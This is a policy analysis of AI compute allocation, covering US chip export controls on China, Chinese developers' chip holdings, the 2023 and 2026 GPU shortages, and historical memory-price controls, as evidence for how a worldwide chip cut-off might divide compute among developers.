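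Smuggling and renting provided about half of China's compute because other buyers could still get new chips. A worldwide cut-off would have prevented that, so smuggling and renting would also have helped China much less.

Chinese substitutes would do much more to raise China's share of compute if chip production stopped elsewhere. Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is too small to stop that share from falling, because the rest of the world is adding more than 30 million. If everyone except Huawei had stopped production at the start of the year, the same output would have raised the Chinese companies' share from 5.8% to almost 10%. If the cut-off also covered foreign memory, Huawei's production would slow as its stockpile ran down.

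## Chinese developers under the same restriction

The American limits on chip exports to China applied to every Chinese buyer. After October 2022, neither ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, nor a new start-up could legally buy an A100. Chinese developers had very different numbers of chips when the limits began, so theirs is the closest recorded case of a uniform control on unequal competitors.

The Chinese case is only a loose match for a uniform restriction. American rivals kept buying the restricted chips, and Chinese developers were never cut off entirely, because they could buy weaker Nvidia chips, buy from Huawei or rent chips abroad. The limits also weren't perfectly equal among Chinese developers. In January 2025 BIS put the start-up Zhipu on a list of companies that need a licence for almost any American technology, so Zhipu has faced a stricter rule than most of its competitors.

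### The platforms bought most of the chips

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, China's largest internet platforms, did not publish how many AI chips they owned in October 2022, but the Financial Times reported in August 2023 that they and Baidu had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, were due in 2023, and the other $4 billion worth of chips in 2024. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 121,000 A800s in total before BIS banned them. If the 2023 deliveries arrived as planned, these four companies got more than 80% of those A800s.

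*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives a figure of 790,000 A800s and H800s, with confirmed sales to the same four companies, while ChinaTalk's figure is 237,500. The lower figure seems more plausible because, at the $10,000 per chip implied by the 2023 order, 790,000 chips would have cost $7.9 billion. That is far more than the four companies had ordered for two years, and the October 2023 rule came before most of that order was due.

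In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China, enough to develop its Hunyuan model for a couple more generations. Tencent still kept buying chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent and ByteDance each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, many of them H20s. The platforms also rented the largest foreign clusters. The biggest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides to ByteDance.

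All three platforms still train large models. Alibaba has probably had the most influence on other developers, who have built more than 100,000 models on its Qwen family, according to Hugging Face.

### What DeepSeek had, and when

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs both. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s before the controls. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* dates the purchase to 2021, while *Deepseek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, dates it to 2020. Those chips were about 5% of the A100s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers bought in those years, an unusually large share for a hedge fund.

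*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the company's engineers, describes the resulting cluster. Nvidia's standard server joins eight A100s with very fast links. High-Flyer left those links out at first and plugged cheaper versions of the chip into ordinary slots. To make up for the slow connections, the engineers wrote software that combines the chips' results on the server's main processors while the chips continue calculating. Each server reached about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's in arithmetic tests, at 60% of the price. With a simpler network as well, the whole cluster cost about half as much as a standard one.

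This experience became more valuable after October 2022, when the chips that Nvidia could still sell in China were the ones with slowed links.

DeepSeek's later holdings are much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia H20 restrictions* breaks down the 50,000 newer Nvidia chips that High-Flyer reportedly obtained. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that American officials told Reuters DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The figure of 16,000 Huawei chips comes from a leaked, unconfirmed transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors, which Feng (2026) describes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. The table uses ChinaTalk's conversion rates for Nvidia's chips and counts each Huawei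 chip as half an H100.

| Chip | Reported number | H100-equivalents | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025, then on and off |
| H100 (disputed) | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| Huawei | 16,000 | 8,000 | Not restricted |

On these numbers, the chips from before the controls make up 9% of DeepSeek's compute, or 12% without the disputed H100s. OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports that Liang, in the transcript, puts the company's total at about 20,000 chips of the H100's generation. With that total, the A100s would still make up only about a sixth of its compute.

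DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on H800s, not the A100s. It used about 2,000 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3. It then turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets in January 2025, with a final stage of 80 hours on 512 H800s. This stage took about 41,000 chip-hours, or 1.5% of what V3's final run took. CTV News reports that DeepSeek used the A100s to prepare for R1 with experiments on a smaller model.

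DeepSeek could probably have trained V3 on its A100s. At equal efficiency, the final run would have taken 10,000 of them a little over five weeks. V3 used a compact number format that A100s don't support, which might have doubled the time, and the weaker links would have added more. The early stock was therefore a partial fallback, but DeepSeek relied mostly on the H800s it got under the first, leaky rule.

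### Start-ups that began with nothing

Moonshot AI, Baichuan and 01.AI started in 2023, after the first rule, so none of them could have stockpiled A100s before it. Zhipu, founded in 2019, worked with researchers at Tsinghua University to train GLM-130B in mid-2022 on 768 A100s, less than a tenth of High-Flyer's cluster.

01.AI tried hardest to catch up by stockpiling chips. Its founder, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, said in late 2023 that the company had borrowed money to buy Nvidia chips before the next restrictions and had enough for about 18 months. Baichuan trained its second generation of models on 1,024 Nvidia A800s in 2023. Both companies have since stopped trying to build the largest models. Lee announced 01.AI's decision in January 2025, and much of the team that trained its models moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Baichuan turned to medicine, and built its 2025 medical model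 on one of Alibaba's Qwen models instead of training one from scratch.

Moonshot and Zhipu continued to develop frontier models. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) named Moonshot's K2.6 as the previous best open model and compared V4 with Zhipu's GLM-5.1. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot got much of its early compute from Alibaba. According to its filings, Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024, and it reportedly provided a large part of that as credit for its cloud service. A start-up with no chips could therefore train on a cloud company's, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States, so owning chips early mattered less in determining who could train models.

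Some start-ups also seem to have got newer chips than the platforms used. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of hardware in published model files. Before training begins, software fills a model with random starting values, in an arrangement that depends on how many processing units the chip has. Some of these values survive training, such as those for symbols absent from the training data. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that an Nvidia B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash exactly, while an older H100 reproduced none.

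DePue found similar traces in models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. But the latest models he checked from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu pointed to the older H100 and H800 generation, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. His method is less conclusive for most of the models than for V4-Flash, because a specially configured AMD chip can produce the same pattern. It also identifies only the chip that created the starting values, not where it was or which chips trained the model. Still, access to the newest chips does not seem to have depended mainly on a company's size.

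### Did early stockpiles decide the outcome?

Moonshot doesn't fit the order we would expect if early stockpiles had decided who stayed near the frontier: the platforms first, then DeepSeek, then Zhipu, with the companies founded in 2023 far behind. Tencent fits it badly too. In February 2025, a year after Lau described its large stock, Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 to its own chatbot, although it had bought several times as many Nvidia chips in 2024 as DeepSeek reportedly had in total.

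The two companies that gave up both started with few or no chips, so a weaker version of the claim could still be true. But this is very little evidence. If we count ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek as the companies with large early stocks, and Zhipu, Moonshot, Baichuan and 01.AI as those without, two companies picked at random from the eight would both come from the second group 21% of the time.

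The early chips now provide only about a tenth of DeepSeek's compute, but they may have mattered more for what engineers learned from using them. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen traces some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer's earlier work on machine learning and on getting more out of its chips. The team had run its own 10,000-chip cluster since 2021 and knew how to keep the chips in use.

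Money explains part of the difference between the platforms and the start-ups. Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 alone. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) puts Moonshot's latest funding round at $3.5 billion, which has to cover everything the company does. Money is less helpful for explaining which start-ups survived, because investors favour the ones that already have good models, and Moonshot's $3.5 billion is partly a result of its success.

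*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, quotes Liang as saying that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chips. High-Flyer could fund DeepSeek for years, and DeepSeek held its first funding round for institutional investors only in July 2026, so his remark may be true of DeepSeek but not of other start-ups.

Liang says much the same about talent, telling investors in the leaked transcript that it is not the bottleneck and that DeepSeek buys every chip it can find at a reasonable price. Someone raising money for chips has a reason to say this, but the complaint is common among Chinese executives. Talent could still explain why one developer does better than another with similar chips. 01.AI's decline suggests that compute also affects talent, since skilled researchers leave a company that can no longer give them enough of it.

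Efficient methods seem to explain Chinese developers' progress under the restriction better than money or talent does. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data the model stores about the preceding text and so reduces the memory needed to serve each user. Another DeepSeek method, group relative policy optimization, reduces the compute needed for one kind of training. The older method uses a second model to estimate how good each answer is likely to be. DeepSeek's method doesn't need that model because it generates several answers to the same question and compares their scores. Hugging Face thinks scarce compute probably encouraged many such methods.

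Moonshot's models are efficient too. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters to process each token. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming Moonshot used as much training text as Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, did for its LongCat 2.0 model. This is about a quarter of the threshold at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run.

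Methods like these spread quickly because Chinese developers publish them. Moonshot's K2, for example, used DeepSeek's latent attention. This helps explain how companies with few chips stayed close to the frontier, but not why Baichuan and 01.AI stopped pursuing it, since they could read the same papers.

LongCat 2.0 shows that chips and money are not enough to develop frontier AI either. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. These were probably similar to Huawei's 910B, which would make the cluster equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, not far below Liang's figure for DeepSeek's total. Third-party tests place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, and well below the leading models. Cunningham judges Meituan's account technically plausible, though nobody outside the company can check it.

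### How much the state allocated

CSIS argued in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. It expected the government to do this, and pointed to a national network for pooling computing power that began in 2022. If the state had concentrated China's chips in one laboratory, a restriction meant to apply equally to all developers would have produced a very concentrated market.

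At least half a dozen Chinese companies trained large models in 2026, even though the state influences who gets chips. That influence has benefited the large platforms, with the first H200 deliveries going to ByteDance and Tencent. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei reportedly allocated 16,000 chips to DeepSeek, whose founder was among the executives who met Xi Jinping in February 2025. But that meeting came after DeepSeek released R1. The government seems to have noticed the company because of its success, so state help can't explain that success.

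Government support can also set a developer back. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, and that the attempt failed for technical reasons and delayed the model. Tom's Hardware describes a different problem, a shortage of H20s, and both may have contributed to the delay. DeepSeek is now trying again to use Huawei chips, this time for its next flagship model, V5. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering chips suited to training in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

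### Rationed service

Chinese developers with good models have often been unable to serve everyone who wanted to use them. After Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped daily sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier number, according to an Asia Society opinion piece. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting usage of the next version. From mid-November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read. People familiar with the matter said it was moving compute to training, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

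Rationing gives up revenue to protect research, but engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because of compute shortages. Alibaba's size evidently did not fully protect its researchers from the shortages.

Training is slower on the chips that remain available. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could complete a training run on the scale of Kimi K3 in about five days, while 50,000 of Huawei's newest training chips would need about 49 days. At the same rate, the 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly has would take about five months. The final run may also use a fifth or less of the project's total compute.

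The November 2026 limits on renting seem to have hurt start-ups first. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without foreign computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

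The platforms are losing access as well, but they have more alternatives. Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, including Enflame, a chip company it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself. In-house designs help these companies less than they help Google, because Chinese factories can't make enough chips for everyone. TSMC has also suspended some Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips, according to Mint's *China's AI race*.

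The new limits also affect the platforms. Lau said of them, "It sets everyone back in China," three years after telling investors that Tencent had plenty of chips. Mint reports that Alibaba might reduce its long-term plans for data centres, and that Chinese cloud companies as a whole expect their AI investment to grow more slowly. If the start-ups' delays continue, chips bought early or designed in-house could matter more than they did when developers could easily rent computing power abroad.

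### A lag of months, with a gap of years in compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so people often use these figures to estimate how far behind China is. DeepSeek's own tests of V4 give a similar impression, with its strongest version beating earlier open models at reasoning and matching leading closed models on many measures.

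DeepSeek had somewhere between 20,000 and 36,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, by Liang's figure and the table above. OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023. DeepSeek was therefore well over two years behind OpenAI in compute, while open models as a group were only months behind in capability.

Several things can make the capability gap smaller than the compute gap. A follower knows which approaches have worked and can skip many failed experiments. It can also train on answers from the leading models, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. DeepSeek offers fewer products than OpenAI does, so it can spend less of its compute serving users. The four-month lag is between the frontier and the best open model from any developer. If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek take turns releasing the best open model, each is more than four months behind for much of the year.

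The short lag is good evidence that tens of thousands of H100-equivalents could produce a model close to the frontier in 2026. It doesn't show that compute was plentiful, because the measurements compare what models can do, not how many people can use them. Kimi K3 would have scored the same whether Moonshot could serve a million subscribers or had to turn them away.

Chinese developers followed rivals that kept buying chips and releasing better models, so their experience doesn't show how followers would do if the leaders were restricted too. Under a uniform control, followers would have fewer new discoveries to copy, but the frontier would also advance more slowly.

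### Statistical studies of affected firms

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, studies export controls with data on many more firms than the handful that train large models. It links American suppliers to their Chinese customers and compares suppliers whose customers came under American export controls with other suppliers, before and after the controls.

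The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. They did not replace the lost customers by moving their supply chains home or to friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what was expected from overall market movements, a combined loss of about $130 billion, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment declined.

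Suppliers also dropped customers they could still legally serve, which is the most relevant result for a uniform chip control. A supplier loses less by dropping a small customer than a large one, and checking each customer takes work. If suppliers respond this way, a rule that treats every buyer alike could still hurt small buyers more. The study doesn't test this because it measures the effects on American sellers, not how the remaining supply was divided among Chinese buyers.

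The study also covers controls on named companies in many industries, most of them unrelated to training AI models. A similar study of AI developers would have to compare companies with large and small chip holdings before and after October 2022. There are few such companies, and most have never disclosed their holdings. They also changed suppliers, borrowed compute from one another and copied one another's methods, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the early chips even with much better data.

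## Shortages that hit every buyer

The controls on China left American companies free to buy chips. In a shortage, the leading companies also have to compete for them. No rule determines who goes without, so chip makers, cloud companies and their customers settle it among themselves. Past shortages are therefore some guide to who would get the remaining chips if a government limited supply and left the rest to the market.

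### Price, contracts and the seller's choice

A seller with too few chips can raise the price until some buyers drop out, honour the contracts it signed earlier, or choose whom to serve. A higher price favours buyers with a lot of cash or very profitable uses. Contracts favour buyers who ordered early and whom the seller trusted to keep paying. These buyers are usually large companies, but a contract also protects a small developer that signed in time. The seller's choice is the hardest to predict, because it may favour its biggest customers or help small ones grow so that the big ones can't dictate terms.

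Suppose a chip maker normally sells 10,000 chips a year at $30,000 each. A rich buyer takes 8,000, and a poor buyer spends its whole $60 million budget on the other 2,000. Production then falls to 5,000 chips, and the maker raises the price until orders match supply. The rich buyer expects to earn $80,000 from each chip, so it keeps ordering 8,000 until the price reaches $80,000, where it would only break even and is willing to take fewer. The poor buyer expects to earn $150,000 from each chip, but its $60 million now buys only 750. The rich buyer gets the other 4,250.

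The poor buyer's share of purchases falls from 20% to 15%, even though it has the better use for the chips. It would need another $100 million to keep buying 2,000 chips. A lender who believed the $150,000 figure would gladly lend the money, so the poor buyer loses out only because lenders are doubtful or slow. The chip maker collects $400 million for 5,000 chips, up from $300 million for 10,000.

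Other ways of dividing the same 5,000 chips give quite different results.

| How the maker allots the chips | Rich buyer | Poor buyer | Poor buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 4,250 | 750 | 15% |
| Rich buyer has a contract for 4,500, the rest auctioned | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |
| Poor buyer has a contract for 2,000, the rest auctioned | 3,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Maker fills half of every order | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

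In the second case, the poor buyer spends all its money on the last 500 chips, at $120,000 each. Someone else's contract can therefore hurt a small buyer more than an open auction would.

### The H100 shortage of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, buyers wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could deliver. The main bottleneck was advanced packaging. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman expected the shortage to last about 18 months. Many buyers waited most of a year for servers, and some resellers asked more than $40,000 for a single chip.

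Nvidia raised its profit margins but did not auction its chips, so it had to choose among buyers who were all willing to pay. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, later said that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's Jensen Huang to dinner and begged him for GPUs. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate fairly and to avoid shipping chips to data centres that weren't ready for them. Avoiding unready data centres is sensible, but it favours companies that already have a finished building and a power supply over those still looking for them.

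Press reports at the time said that Nvidia was favouring smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, over the hyperscalers, several of which were designing chips to replace Nvidia's. This fits Omdia's estimates for 2023, in which Amazon got about 50,000 H100s and CoreWeave about 40,000, although Amazon's cloud business had roughly 400 times CoreWeave's revenue. But Nvidia did not limit supply to all large buyers this way, since Microsoft and Meta got about 150,000 each by the same estimates.

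Getting the chips also helped CoreWeave raise money. Nvidia invested $100 million in the company in April 2023, and in August CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. A seller that picks a small buyer can therefore end the cash shortage that would have kept that buyer out of an auction.

But use of the chips spread much less than ownership did. Microsoft, which needed compute for itself and for OpenAI, provided 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024, so it was renting a good part of the chips that Nvidia had steered away from hyperscalers like Microsoft. Inflection AI, a start-up that Nvidia also backed, planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff.

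Depending on a seller's goodwill can also discourage buyers from dealing with its competitors. Jonathan Ross, who ran the rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that customers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to competitors. Ross had an interest in saying so, but a buyer waiting a year for chips would have little reason to test whether Nvidia would delay their order.

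The shortage eased in 2024 as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, but the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute kept rising until the end of 2025, while H100 rental prices mostly fell. Nvidia's choices in 2023 may have kept compute a little less concentrated than it would otherwise have been, though too much else changed in those years to be sure.

### Rents and advance commitments in 2026

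Compute became scarce again early in 2026, mainly because people used AI much more. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By May the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

Expensive memory made the shortages worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of computer memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations. Higher prices were thus enough to delay supply, which is a partial exception to Akimitsu's argument that the real danger is losing an input altogether, because a more expensive input barely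 changes the cost of the product built from it.

The 30% is an average, and the figure differs widely between chips and periods. The table adds a later SemiAnalysis figure from Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, data from the price tracker Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, and an index from the start-up Liquid Compute in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

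| Chip | Period | Rise in rent |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | 38% |
| H100, one-year contract | Year to October 2026 | 60% |
| H100 (Ornn) | January to October 2026 | 35% |
| B200 (Ornn) | January to October 2026 | 120% |
| H200 (Ornn) | January to October 2026 | 160% |
| B300 (Liquid Compute) | Year to the end of October 2026 | 70% |

Most of these figures come from firms that arrange rentals or run exchanges for them, and the venture capital firm that published Ornn's data invests in AI. But the figures all show rental prices rising, and even the old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January.

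Price only partly determined who got this compute. For short rentals, providers usually set a fixed hourly price and seldom change it, so when demand rises they run out before they raise the price. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

The largest buyers got most of their compute through four- and five-year contracts, each for 24,000 to 48,000 or more of Nvidia's newest chips. A cloud company has good reason to prefer such a customer, because it can negotiate one deal instead of possibly dozens and use the contract to get a bank loan for the chips. Often a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the compute on to the AI developer, which reassures the bank further. A start-up can't offer these advantages, even if it is willing to pay the same hourly price.

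Anthropic lined up $517 billion of deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. By 10 November its commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, came to about $900.9 billion, according to a regulatory filing described in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. That is eleven times what it raised when it went public later that month. Part of the total is a ceiling that Anthropic can cancel, so the figure overstates what the company must spend, but the commitments still give it a place in the queue for computing capacity.

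Large developers also renewed their contracts for older H100 chips in 2026, some until 2028. Normally they would have moved to newer chips, and smaller customers could have rented the H100s at lower prices.

### What the shortage did to smaller developers

Early in the boom, a small company could rent a cluster from a cloud provider without a long commitment. By the autumn of 2026, providers wanted multi-year contracts, often with 30% paid upfront, Hindustan Times reports. Some also asked start-ups for a guarantor.

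These terms matter more than the hourly price. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year cost about $15 million at the October 2025 price and about $21 million at the March 2026 price. A three-year contract at the March price comes to $62 million. With a 30% deposit, the developer would have to pay $18.5 million before using any chips, which is more than a full year's rental at the October price.

A long contract also forces a young company to guess how much it will grow. If it rents too many chips, the payments could bankrupt it, and if it rents too few, it has to turn users away. A large developer can survive the same mistake, or move the spare chips to another product.

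In India, customers renewing one-year H100 contracts face price rises of 50 to 70%, an executive at the cloud company Neysa told Mint (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*). Two years ago most of his clients wanted contracts of 6 to 12 months, but some now sign for at least three years to protect themselves. Funding for Indian AI start-ups rose from $1.5 billion in 2025 to $1.9 billion in 2026, while the number of deals fell from 205 to 99, so the average deal grew from about $7 million to $19 million. Computing bills are only one possible reason for the shift to fewer, larger deals, but start-ups that raised nothing are poorly placed to put down deposits.

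Small developers have found some ways round the shortages, but these help start-ups that already have a well-connected investor. The start-up programme Y Combinator opened its own cluster in July, after one of its companies could not find a suitable contract for 120 GPUs for two months. Other investors reserve chips or guarantee contracts for the companies they back. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes firms that used to resell rented compute and now buy hardware, which they could not do under a cut-off.

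Researchers inside the richest companies also ran short of compute. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later he told a team that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. In a freeze, DeepMind's access to Google's reserve would depend partly on how Google's managers settled disputes over compute.

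In November 2026 chips became easier to rent for some buyers. After the American government moved against rentals to Chinese companies, data centres in Asia that had counted on those customers began to offer their chips to American ones. The Business Times reports that the rent for a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent them out.

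SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report that Sen relays in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. This brought small customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google already had. If the report is right, small customers had been paying a large premium for the same kind of chip. It isn't clear that the shortage is over, since several rental indices stayed fairly stable, according to a TechCrunch analysis summarised in UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？*. Those indices mostly cover the smaller cloud companies.

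### Colossus 1 gets a new user

The Colossus 1 rental was the largest known transfer of existing compute during the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), SpaceXAI began building the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in April 2024, and Anthropic has apparently used it since June 2026.

The deal didn't change who owned the compute, but SpaceXAI gave up the use of about 45% of what it had used at the end of 2025, and Anthropic gained about 23%. The deal took effect quickly because nobody had to make a chip or build anything. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for paying users of Claude Code, its programming tool (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*).

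SpaceX had reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer data centre. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites. The chips were worth more to a company with enough paying customers to use them fully.

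The rent was also high. The first agreements came to $15 billion a year, and Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion to build and equip with chips. Even allowing for electricity and the part of Colossus 2 that the rent also covers, SpaceX could recover that cost in a year or two. In a freeze, when nobody could build a competing site, an owner might charge even more.

Anthropic's access is much less secure than ownership would be. Either side could end the original agreements with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). Musk has also said that SpaceX may take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, and Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide whether it had. The two companies later expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, with about $3.1 billion a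 month due once SpaceX delivers everything. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027.

For now, SpaceX also needs Anthropic's money. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. A cut-off could still hurt Anthropic more, because SpaceX could find another tenant more easily than Anthropic could find another data centre of that size. Anthropic also asked Meta for compute, but Meta declined for the time being.

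Even if no one can buy new chips, different developers could still end up using the existing ones, because an owner that had fallen behind in AI could make more money by renting out its chips than by using them itself.

### Memory prices after the 1986 agreement

Governments have restricted the supply of chips before, though for a different purpose. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's DRAM, the main working memory of a computer. American makers accused them of selling it below cost, and most of the Americans, including Intel, stopped making it.

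Under the US–Japan semiconductor agreement of September 1986, the Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from its production costs. The Japanese trade ministry, MITI, monitored prices in export markets outside the United States. In early 1987 MITI pressed the companies to produce less so they would have fewer surplus chips to sell cheaply. The minimum prices applied to both large and small foreign buyers, but not to buyers in Japan.

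Memory normally gets cheaper every year, but it became more expensive after the agreement. A 256-kilobit chip, the standard size, cost around $2 in 1986. In 1988, buyers without contracts paid several times as much, while prices for those with contracts rose much less. Economists disagree about how much of the increase the agreement caused, because personal computer sales were booming and manufacturers were having trouble moving to the next size of chip.

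Sellers profited, including the Japanese companies the agreement was supposed to restrain. By some estimates they earned several billion extra dollars in 1988, part of which they could spend on their next factories. Micron, one of the few remaining American makers, went from losses to a profit of almost $100 million. Samsung was new to the business and had no minimum prices to obey. High prices helped it make its first large profits in memory, and by the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker.

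Computer companies that bought their memory from others did badly. Apple raised the prices of some Macintosh models in 1988, then lost money when memory prices fell again because it had stocked up at high prices. IBM and Japanese computer companies such as NEC and Toshiba were better protected because they made much of their own memory. Google would be similarly protected today if a control exempted chips that companies design for themselves. In 1989 several American computer and chip companies planned a joint memory factory called US Memories, but they dropped the plan in January 1990, when memory was cheap and plentiful again.

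The 1988 memory chip shortage is better evidence about how sellers behave than about which buyers stay ahead. Computer companies sold their memory chips inside their products and needed more for every new machine, so a large existing stock helped them much less than it would help an AI developer under a cut-off today.

### When a law causes the scarcity

Rising demand caused most of the 2026 shortage. The world's supply of compute was still growing quickly, so a small developer could have more chips than the year before and still fall behind. The developers whose products caused the shortage also had the revenue to outbid others, so compute became more concentrated as demand rose. A legal limit could take effect when demand was flat, and small developers would then face less competition for the remaining chips.

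High prices also tend to end an ordinary shortage by paying for new factories, as they did after 2023, but a control would block that. If buyers expected the shortage to last, they would offer more for long contracts, and chip owners would have more reason to keep their chips for themselves.

The biggest difference is that a law can determine who gets the chips. It could limit every buyer to the same number, reserve some chips for small developers, or require a permit for each chip and auction the permits. With an auction, the maker in the earlier example could sell its 5,000 chips at the old price of $30,000, and buyers would pay the government another $50,000 for each permit. The government would collect $250 million that would otherwise have gone to the chip maker.

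The permits alone would not help the poor buyer, which would still pay $80,000 per chip and get 750. If the government gave it 1,000 free permits, it could buy 1,000 chips for $30 million and another 375 at $80,000 each. Those 1,375 chips would be more than a quarter of the supply, a larger share than it had before the shortage. But if the law allowed rentals, a rich developer could still offer enough money to rent them.

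## Proposals for limits that bind everyone

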